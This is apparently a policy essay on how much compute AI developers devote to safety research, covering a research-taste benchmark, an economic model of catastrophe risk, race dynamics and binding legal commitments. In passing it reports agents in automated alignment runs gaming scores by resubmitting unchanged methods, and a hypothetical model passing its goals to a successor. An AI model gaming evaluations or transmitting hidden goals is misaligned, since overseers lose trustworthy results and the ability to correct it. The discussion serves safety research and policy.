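The agents had benchmarks to aim at, but much of safety research is deciding which questions are worth asking. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can do this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals, which ten safety researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and could then change their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was very confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other.

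Other experts agreed with that researcher's choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance with only 92 pairs. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce.

The test also measured whether more computation helps. Fable 5 scored 48 percent when it thought briefly and 60 percent when it thought for as long as it could. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. None of the other four models in the comparison improved in both formats, so more compute seems to improve judgement only in models that already have some.

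There are good reasons not to read too much into the scores. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, so the test leaves out most of the cases that experts find difficult. A commenter on *TASTE*'s LessWrong page calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that Fable 5 had used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Both the people and the model might do better with more time. Still, the models did badly on pairs where an expert thought the difference was obvious.

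Choosing experiments poorly wastes compute. *TastyBench* describes research taste as a "compute efficiency multiplier", because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. If half of a team's experiments are worth running rather than a quarter, the team gets twice as much from the same share of compute. Safety researchers who choose experiments well may therefore add more than a large increase in chips would.

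Someone also has to check the results. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, examined three automated alignment projects. Each run produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon, and researchers who looked through the logs often got the wrong impression. The models sometimes cheated when told to raise a score. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a monitor found cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts. In most of those, agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

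The mistakes may be worse when no benchmark can detect them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to mislead them. Research agents share weights, training and data, so Bowkis and colleagues expect them to make some of the same mistakes.

Adding agents does little to reduce errors they share. If half the variance in each agent's error is common to all of them, averaging the results of ten agents reduces the variance to 55 percent of a single agent's. Averaging a thousand would only reduce it to just over 50 percent. A developer that went from ten agents to a thousand would use a hundred times the compute and get evidence that looked stronger but was hardly more reliable.

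This seriously weakens the claim that compute can replace researchers. It matters less when agents work on well-defined failures, where a hidden test can expose a bad method. For the open-ended work that Superalignment was meant to do, a shortage of people who can evaluate research may limit progress long before a shortage of chips does.

### Findings that would favour each side

A developer could estimate the compute exponent for its safety work by changing a team's compute allocation and measuring the effect. If a team with twice the compute fixed 37 percent more failures on hidden tests, that would match Greenblatt's 0.45. If it fixed only 10 percent more, the exponent would be about 0.14, and the company should probably look for more researchers before giving the team more chips. A safety team that regularly leaves part of its allocation unused is also more likely to be short of people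 or ideas than of compute.

To find out how often small models are enough, researchers could also take a few dozen methods that worked on small models and test them on a leading model doing tasks that last several days. If nearly all of them still worked, safety teams could do most of their research with little compute and would need the largest models only for a final check. If many failed, or if methods that had looked useless on small models turned out to work, as the confidence method did in 2023, the case for giving safety research a large share of compute would be much stronger.

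The case for giving an automated alignment researcher more compute depends largely on whether models become good judges of research. A model that matched the experts' 77 percent on new proposals, and whose own projects held up when people checked them, could turn more compute into more useful safety work. But if models continue to do little better than chance when choosing between proposals, extra agents will mostly produce more results for a few experts to read.

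Developers could also record how often methods found by safety agents end up in the training of more capable models. A larger share of compute would mostly improve safety if this were rare, but if it were common, part of the extra compute would speed up the capability progress that safety researchers are trying to keep up with.

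## Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

If a developer gives its safety researchers more chips, it has to take most of them from either customers or capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the two sources in an economic model of one laboratory. In the model, a regulator wants to lower the probability of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The regulator also limits how much service customers lose and allows no new capability to be delayed by more than 12 months.

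### The model

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The period lasts 18 months if the laboratory develops at full speed. The laboratory's total compute doubles every six months.

The laboratory divides its compute among three uses, and the shares add up to one:

x + s + i = 1

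Here x is the share of compute for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for serving customers (inference). Gan assumes starting shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. Safety therefore gets 5 of the 55 percentage points that go to research, or 9 percent, which is not far from the 6 percent Anthropic reported.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. Each month it grows by

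growth of F = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

K is total compute, so x × K is the compute for capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of that research when the laboratory's best model has capability F. Gan assumes that this productivity rises tenfold over the period, because better models help more with research. The exponent of 0.5 means that a laboratory with half the research compute progresses 71 percent as fast. Because total compute keeps growing, halving the research share delays the end of the period by only four months, from month 18 to month 22.

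Safety research builds up knowledge, S, each month by

growth of S = σ × y(s)

σ is the knowledge that a month of safety research adds at the usual 5 percent share, which Gan sets at 0.086. The function y(s) raises this amount when safety gets a larger share.

The hazard, λ, is the monthly risk of a catastrophe if none has happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × growth of F] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger of having a model with capability F in use for a month, and k(F) is the danger of advancing capability, per unit gained. The last factor, in which e is about 2.718, shrinks both dangers as knowledge grows. Every 0.69 units of S halve the hazard. A year of safety research at a 5 percent share adds 1.03 units, which cuts the hazard of every later model to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

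The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period. For example, an H of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent.

Slowing capability research therefore gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous model arrives, but it also means the laboratory keeps each model in use for longer.

### What extra safety compute buys

Gan assumes that half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because researchers can study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

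y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%)

| Safety share | Calculation | Gain in learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | None |
| 10% | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.41 = 1.21 | 21% |
| 14.77% | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.72 = 1.36 | 36% |
| 25% | 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.24 = 1.62 | 62% |

On Gan's numbers, the returns to compute diminish faster for safety learning than they do for capability research in Greenblatt's formula. With 5.5 times the compute, capability research would go 2.2 times as fast on Greenblatt's preferred numbers, while safety learning would go 1.7 times as fast on Gan's.

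Small gains in learning still matter, because knowledge accumulates and lowers the hazard exponentially. Over 18 months, a 5 percent share produces 1.55 units of knowledge and a 14.77 percent share produces 2.11. The hazard at the end of the period is 43 percent lower with the larger share.

The 14.77 percent share is the most that customers can fund at a constant rate if the regulator lets them lose 11.5 percent of the value of their service during the period. Their share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, a loss of more than a fifth. Customers lose proportionally less value than compute because Gan assumes that value grows with the square root of compute, which makes their last chips worth less to them than their average chip.

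### The price of each source

If the extra compute for safety research comes from customers, they get less service during the takeoff period, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. Taking it from capability research also delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time. Each percentage point of compute therefore lowers the hazard by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers, but customers wait longer for better models.

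When the period ends, the laboratory no longer needs its capability research, and how much customers lose by waiting until then depends on how many of the freed chips they can use. If they can use all of them, their share of the compute jumps from 45 to 95 percent, so they lose a lot with each month of delay. If they can use none, perhaps because the data centres suit training better than serving customers, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose much less.

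The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute into safety once safety's share has reached 14.77 percent. Gan measures lost services against everything customers would have received during the takeoff period at full speed.

| | From customers | From capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips | From capability research, if they can use none |
|---|---|---|---|
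| Delay to the end of the period | None | 0.11 months | 0.11 months |
| Reduction in H | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Customer services lost | 1.26% | 2.11% | 1.18% |
| Reduction in H per 1% of services lost | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.035 |

Taking compute from customers is better value than taking it from capability research if customers end up with more than 63.5 percent of the compute after the period ends. Below that share, capability research is the better source.

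This answer depends on how much of its compute the laboratory uses for research. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent, it is the better source whatever happens afterwards, because each point taken from it causes less delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That includes free users, safety work and Anthropic's own use of its models, so the true research share may be below 64 percent. If it is above 64 percent, capability research should give up the compute. OpenAI put about half of its 2025 compute spending into research, so the original answer would hold for OpenAI.

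How quickly extra service loses value for customers matters even more. Gan cites estimates that, in the short run, a 1 percent fall in the price of AI tokens raises their use by only slightly more than 1 percent. In the model, this would mean that customers value their existing service highly but gain little from more. Taking compute from capability research would then sacrifice less value in every case. Buyers may respond more strongly to prices over longer periods, which would weaken this conclusion.

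A shortage of safety researchers also favors taking compute from capability research. If nine-tenths of safety learning needed no dedicated compute, taking chips from customers would add little, while slowing capability research would give the researchers more time. Slowing capability research would then cause the smaller loss, however many of the freed chips customers could use later. The same is true if the regulator asks for a larger sacrifice. Once customers have given up about 30 percent of their services, taking more from them causes a greater loss than slowing capability research, even if they get all the freed chips later. Gan's baseline answer, that customers should give up the compute, is therefore fragile.

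### Spending the compute early

A laboratory can lower the risk further, without taking more compute from customers, by giving safety a large share at first and reducing that share later. The table shows the probability of catastrophe when all the extra compute comes from customers.

| Safety share | Starting from 75% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.77% throughout | 58% | 16% |
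| More than a third at first, then falling to 5% | 51% | 14% |

These results follow from assumed risk judgments and are not estimates of real risk. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The 25 percent is the forecasting group Samotsvety's probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Gan also chose the productivity of safety research to fit the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime would lower the risk from 75 percent to 40, which he treated as the effect of a 12-month pause. If the pause lowered the risk to 50 percent instead of 40, the early spending plan would leave it at 58 percent rather than 51.

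A simpler plan does almost as well. It gives safety research about 26 percent of compute for roughly the first 12 months and then returns it to 5 percent. This plan lowers the probability from 75 to 52 percent.

Devoting compute to safety research early works because the findings can reduce only the danger that comes after them, and by the last month most of the danger has passed. In Gan's baseline, three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes only the last three months. Giving up a given share of compute early also takes less from customers, because the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models then.

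In the model, learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the amount, so researchers learn as much per month from 5 percent of a small stock as from 5 percent of a stock eight times as large. The growth in chips is therefore a reason to spend early, when the same share takes fewer chips. The assumption is questionable for experiments that need many chips. If the part of learning that uses compute also grew with the square root of total compute, the growth in chips would no longer be a reason to spend early, though the benefit of learning before the danger arrives would remain.

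Waiting could be better if stronger models made safety research much more productive. In Gan's baseline, the safety share should grow relative to the customer share only if safety research's productivity rises more than 3.2-fold over the period. OpenAI's 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher relied on this kind of increase.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a more drastic option, in which the laboratory first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows its original development plan. After a year its total compute has quadrupled, so one-eighth of its chips can do the capability research that half of them would have done before. The rest are free for other uses, including more safety research. This lowers the probability from 75 to 8 percent, even when safety research is less productive than in the baseline. But customers lose 13 percent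 of five years of services, compared with only about 0.4 percent for the 51 percent result.

### When safety work also advances capability

Gan also tests capability spillover by assuming that each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research compute would. Spillover could make dangerous models arrive sooner, but it raises the probability of catastrophe only slightly, from 58.1 to 58.7 percent at a constant safety share of 14.5 percent.

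Most of the loss is a missed opportunity to lower the probability. A regulator who knew about the spillover could have lowered it to about 53 percent with the same harm to customers. Safety work would also produce some of the progress expected from capability research, so the laboratory could move more compute into safety with less delay. A regulator who fixes the share in advance, without knowing about the spillover, can't take advantage of this.

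Gan counts faster progress as a saving because customers get better models sooner. Someone who wants capability research to slow down would still see that spillover as a drawback.

### Testing the assumptions

The productivity of safety research is the least supported number in the model, because nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the risk of catastrophe. The table shows how the results change when Gan varies one assumption at a time and holds the underlying dangers fixed.

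| Assumption | Probability with 5% for safety | Probability with 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Early knowledge loses half its value by the end | 87% | 77% |
| Learning also grows with total compute | 59% | 35% |
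| A quarter of the danger from a model in use continues after the period | 96% | 85% |
| All of that danger continues after the period | 99.98% | 99.25% |

In Gan's model, nearly tripling the safety share of compute barely reduces the risk if safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, but removes a large part of it if the research is somewhat more productive. The model is therefore better suited to comparing sources of compute for safety research than to deciding how much a developer should allocate.

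The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because an advanced AI that is still under control could help align its successors. If the danger continues, the probabilities of catastrophe are much higher, but the choice between the two sources hardly changes. The customer share at which neither source is the better choice rises from 63.5 to at most 66.2 percent.

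Gan assumes that the regulator can see exactly how the laboratory uses its compute, but Anthropic plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to its prospectus. Labelling capability research as safety research could remove much of the benefit. If 5 of the 14.77 percentage points of compute labelled as safety were capability research, the gain in learning would fall from 36 to 20 percent, and capability research would have 55 percent of the compute rather than 50.

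Finally, the model has only one laboratory, which does not seek profit and has no rivals that react to it. The 12-month limit on delays represents competition.

### Why competing developers spend too little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes companies' weak incentive to prevent harm to others as a market failure and warns that a company can lose market share if it delays a release for more testing. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the problem, in which teams skimp on safety precautions to build a powerful AI first.

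*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to build artificial general intelligence first, while safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. With enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects the technology to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

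Extra compute can therefore help or harm. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it can still lower the risk when there are few firms, because they use some of the resources for safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts three competing laboratories into the same takeoff period. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it lowers H by at least

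N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories (3), and r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), which measures how much the laboratories prefer earlier profits. κ measures how strongly a month's lead improves a laboratory's odds of winning the market (0.075), and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner (0.5). The sum is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. If the three laboratories decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025, because each would count the whole danger rather than a third of it and none could gain by getting ahead.

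Competition for the market accounts for most of this difference in Gan's baseline, but that is largely because he set κ to the value that makes racing laboratories spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the reduction a racing laboratory requires falls from 0.083 to 0.017.

The models differ on whether one cautious company can change the race. UChicago Harris reports that, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to more safety. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and some may speed up. When one of his three laboratories cuts capability research almost to zero, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. It falls to 6 percent if all three make the same cut.

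Self-interest can be enough to make competing firms slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time. When the risk is low, both race. At intermediate risk they may race or hold back, and at high risk racing at full speed is no longer in their interest. Holding back becomes harder if the firms can hide new AI models from each other, because one can build a lead before the other responds. But safety improves at a fixed rate in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so it can't show how much compute the firms would give to safety research.

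The risk may change as companies grow, even if they keep the same share of compute for safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Suppose both improve with the square root of compute, but each 1 percent gain in performance makes safety 1.5 percent worse. Doubling the compute for both then lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 16 percent. If each 1 percent gain makes safety only 0.5 percent worse, the odds improve by 19 percent.

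An industry-wide rule could force every developer to raise its safety share, but rivals might treat the extra safety as a reason to go faster. Under Gan's equations, raising the safety share to 25 percent at all three laboratories would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 46 percent if capability research stayed at 50 percent. If the laboratories are racing, however, they raise capability research to 75 percent, and the probability falls only to 54 percent.

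The laboratories take all this compute from customers, who end up with none. Gan's laboratories earn nothing from serving customers during the race, but a real company needs that income and wouldn't go that far. The same incentive could still lead it to take some compute from customers. If a rule sets only a minimum safety share, a developer can take the required compute from customers and still speed up its capability research.

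## Turning a promised share into a binding one

No law today requires AI developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research. Every figure so far is one that a developer chose to publish or promised to meet.

A promise of compute becomes a commitment when it states a quantity and a period for delivering it, entitles someone to complain, and sets a penalty for breach. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had a vague quantity and a four-year period without a schedule, and it included no right to complain and no penalty. The table compares that kind of pledge with three stronger forms.

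| Form | Quantity | Period | Who can complain | Cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge in a blog post | Whatever the developer writes | Whatever the developer writes | Anyone, but usually with no legal right | Bad press and lost staff |
| Safety framework under California's SB 53 | Only if the developer includes one | Until the developer changes the framework | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
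| Statement to customers or investors | The figure stated | The period it covers | Federal agencies and, in some cases, investors | Orders, fines or damages |
| Compute floor in a statute | A legal minimum | As long as the law applies | A regulator | Whatever penalty the law provides |

Even a pledge in a blog post gives staff and journalists something to hold a company to. A researcher who joined OpenAI because of its pledge could in principle have sued over it, but would have needed to prove a clear promise and a personal loss. The pledge's wording alone would have made that very difficult.

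### A share in a safety framework

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance.

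The law doesn't require a compute share. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research. But a developer could promise in its framework to use at least 5 percent of its compute for safety research every quarter, and that promise would have all four parts. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report violations, which would have mattered to the people who described Superalignment's budget anonymously.

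The penalty is small compared with the value of the compute. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so giving safety one percentage point less than it promised would free $500 million of compute for other work. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or about ten minutes of that spending. Even if a court treated every day of a year-long shortfall as a separate violation, the maximum total would be $365 million. SB 53 also has an exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would probably cover an honest mistake in sorting safety work from capability work.

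A developer can also change its framework without anyone's permission, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company that expected to miss its promised share could therefore lower the share first.

Penalties may also encourage companies to put less in their frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls it a weaker version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI committed to work with outsiders on testing in the older document, but wrote in the new one only that it "may solicit and obtain input". A developer that treats its legal framework this way is unlikely to commit voluntarily to a compute share.

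### Statements to customers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can also act when a company's claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. Suppose a company advertises that 10 percent of its compute goes to safety research when the true figure is 1 percent. The claim is misleading, but the FTC would still have to show that it mattered to customers. It might matter to a hospital choosing a supplier but not to someone paying for help with spreadsheets. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order rather than a fine, and fines follow if the company breaks the order.

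Securities law applies when a company misleads investors about something important to their decisions. In most fraud cases, investors have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. They have an easier case if the false statement is in the registration documents for a share sale, because the company can then be liable without intent to deceive. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, less than two weeks before its chief executive published an essay on slowing AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). OpenAI is reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner.

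Three kinds of statement would probably escape these rules:

- **Vague claims.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. Courts generally treat such language as too vague for investors to rely on.
- **Forecasts.** A listed company has some protection for statements about the future if it labels them as such and adds meaningful warnings. A promised share for next year is therefore harder to enforce than a reported share for last year.
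- **Silence.** A company that publishes no safety share has usually misled nobody. It gets into trouble if it publishes a figure and leaves out something that makes the figure misleading, such as the fact that most of the compute ran customer filters.

Securities law also lets investors sue, but not the public, whom the promise is meant to protect. Investors recover money when the truth comes out and the share price falls. If a company quietly moves chips from safety research to paying customers, its profits may rise and its investors may have no loss to recover, while the public bears the extra risk.

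Dean and Larsen nevertheless advise developers to publish their compute allocations through these channels. They suggest a report every two weeks with the allocation, the method behind it, the estimated error, the rates used to convert between chip types, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects. The reports would start as part of the SB 53 framework and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures, or to a regulation with serious penalties. They accept that executives could still lie, or not know what their staff were hiding, but they expect the threat of liability to make a chief executive and board check the numbers much more carefully before signing.

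Audited company accounts seem a better place than a blog post to report the share of compute that a developer spends on safety research. But a developer that truthfully reported a falling share would break no rule. A promised share would be binding only if the reported figures were checked against a minimum that the developer had already accepted.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

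OpenAI had a chance to accept such a minimum in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain reviews the agreements point by point, and none of the commitments it lists reserves compute, money or staff for safety research.

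The closest thing to a binding share is OpenAI's duty to give its nonprofit parent the personnel and resources it needs, free of charge. The duty covers support for the nonprofit, which oversees the company, but not the company's own research. The detailed agreement isn't public. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI may not be complying, because the nonprofit appears to have no staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

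Other concessions deal with decisions rather than resources. Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. The nonprofit's safety committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, and its chair testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay. It could perhaps also require more safety research before a release, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's powers.

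The agreements would still be a good place for a compute promise, because two officials with legal authority already monitor OpenAI, the company must publish a report on its mission every year, and California's attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The parties would only have needed to add the amount of compute and the period it covers. As the agreements stand, OpenAI could halve its safety compute without breaching any concession on the list, unless someone showed that the directors had done it for profit.

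### Floors of 70 and 25 percent

The most detailed proposal for a statutory floor is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of "pacing", or deliberately moderating, automated AI research.

The government would require each leading developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute for external inference and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Both minimums are examples, and the government would adjust them after measuring how quickly models were improving. Auditors with access similar to that of senior employees would check the allocation.

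The safety floor would start much lower, at about 5 percent. The AI Futures Project chose a level at which the public would be "fine even if all of it were effectively spent on capabilities". Officials would then adjust the publication rules until the compute produced useful safety work without much capability progress, and raise the floor towards 25 percent. The table applies the floors to the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, assuming a 70 percent inference floor from the start.

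| | External inference | Published safety research | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting floor of 5 percent | 1,218,000 | 87,000 | 435,000 |
| Later floor of 25 percent | 1,218,000 | 435,000 | 87,000 |

Even the starting floor is about four times as large as 20 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023. It is also higher than the 3.6 percent of total compute that Anthropic's reported figure implies. At the later floor, capability research would have less than a tenth of the roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using for all its research.

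The floors leave only 5 percent of compute for everything else. In Dean and Larsen's example of a developer that isn't pacing, 7 percent of compute is idle and 4 percent runs safeguard classifiers, which together exceed that 5 percent. A workable law would have to measure the floors against chips in use and count classifiers as part of serving customers. Otherwise, a developer could break the law because too many of its machines had failed.

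The inference floor also has a loophole. A developer could sell an outside firm access to its model, have the firm use it to generate training data, and then buy the data. The compute would count as external inference even though it was helping to produce a stronger model. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data.

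### Publication instead of classification

A regulator enforcing a safety floor would struggle to classify work that improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this problem by making publication the test. Auditors would check that a developer had published the work, and wouldn't have to decide whether it counted as safety or capability research. The group credits Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, with inspiring the idea.

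The test relies on competition. Suppose one of three rival developers spends $10 million of compute on finding a better training method, and the method saves each company that uses it $30 million. If the developer keeps the method secret, it gains $20 million and a lead over its rivals. If it has to publish, each rival saves $30 million without paying for the research, which leaves the developer $10 million behind each of them. It would therefore do better to run such experiments on compute it doesn't have to open to the public.

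The developer is still $20 million better off than if it had done nothing. Publication removes the competitive reason to pass off capability research as safety research, but some of this work will pay for itself anyway. Such work will also remain attractive if the published method works well only with the company's secret code, or if rivals have to wait a year to read about it. The AI Futures Project doesn't specify how soon developers would have to publish.

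Results and code would be public by default, except for code that an auditor had agreed in advance to keep secret, for example because it revealed a model's architecture. Researchers could ask for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and be instructed to ensure that any capability progress was made public. Developers could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

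The exceptions would need to be fairly wide. Publishing a full account of how a model helped plan a biological weapon, or of a new way to defeat a company's monitoring, could do more harm than keeping it private. A developer might also challenge the rule in court. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation when it forces a company to reveal them.

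### The authors' doubts

The AI Futures Project admits that publication could make safety research less useful. Developers would avoid using their newest models and production code in experiments they had to publish, although those systems most need testing. They might use small open models instead and neglect failures that appear only in leading models. A 25 percent share could then produce less than its size suggests.

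As an alternative, the AI Futures Project suggests letting developers keep safety research private. Auditors would then verify that the work was about safety and estimate how much its capability findings would benefit the company. This would protect more realistic experiments, but it would require auditors to make the judgments that publication was supposed to avoid.

Under either version, the safety work would also produce some capability progress. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent used for safety advances capability as much as another 5 percent spent on capability research would. This one-fifth rate, which Gan also used, doubles the effective share for capability research from 5 to 10 percent.

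The group's most serious doubt is about timing, because it finds that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. It would rather slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and stronger models can help with safety research. Growth in compute adds to the problem. If a developer's total compute tripled every year, capability research cut from 50 to 5 percent of that total would be back to its original amount in about two years.

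### A limit on risk instead

The AI Futures Project would therefore prefer a limit on risk. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each developer's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a legal maximum. The group gives the example of an average of about 1 percent a month for each of three companies, derived from an overall risk of 40 percent during the takeoff period.

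That is an enormous risk to permit, as the authors acknowledge, and the monthly limit depends heavily on how long the period lasts. Three companies that each run a 1 percent risk every month reach a combined risk of 40 percent after about 17 months. If slower development stretched the period to 30 months, the combined risk would be about 60 percent, and keeping it at 40 percent would require a monthly limit nearer 0.6 percent for each company.

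A risk limit has the advantage of rewarding whatever makes development safer. If a developer caught a model trying to pass on its own goals to its successor, a compute floor would let the developer carry on as long as it spent the required share of compute on safety research. Under a risk limit, the developer would have to stop using the model or persuade the assessors that it had fixed the problem. It would also have a reason to choose a safer design even if that design needed more computing power.

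A limit on near-term risk depends on numbers that nobody knows how to estimate well, and companies would press assessors to lower them. A hostile government could also use inflated estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute floor is harder to abuse because it applies equally to every developer, and a false count of compute is easier to expose than a biased judgment about risk. The AI Futures Project also warns that a risk limit might not encourage research that takes years to pay off, the kind of research a safety share is supposed to fund. A modest floor could therefore be useful alongside a risk limit.

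The group has since moved towards stronger measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

### Moving compute only when risk rises

IFP offers a more cautious version of pacing. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks, and at what point. If a developer crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from the risky work to serving customers, building applications, or research on safer models and society's defences.

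IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to write guidelines on how developers should divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. They would also explain how to reallocate compute without ruining the companies. IFP doesn't propose a percentage. It stresses that it isn't asking anyone to commit to the guidelines yet, and crossing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of a reallocation. IFP wants companies to publish breakdowns of their compute but opposes requiring this by law.

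By the four-part test, this is a plan to make a commitment later. Its advantage is that it delays the slowdown until there is evidence of danger, so little is lost if automated research turns out to be less dangerous than people fear. Waiting suits a limit on capability research better than it suits safety research, which in Gan's model does the most good early. A developer that waited for a warning before expanding its safety work might have plenty of chips but too little time to learn from the experiments it ran on them.

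IFP also suggests that CAISI could subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams, which would give them more without taking chips from other teams. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year. Even if all of that were spent on compute at $1.30 per GPU-hour, it would keep only about 7,400 H100s running, or 0.4 percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025.

### Amodei's alternative

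In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argues that safety investment is no longer enough and that developers must also slow down. His plan has three steps, none of which sets a share of compute for safety research. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

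The evaluators could make a compute promise more credible, because one of their jobs would be to check that a company was keeping its commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who found that Anthropic had fallen short of a promised share of compute for safety could report it, but couldn't fine the company or reassign any of its chips.

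Anthropic has since made promises about time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles, including speed limits. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

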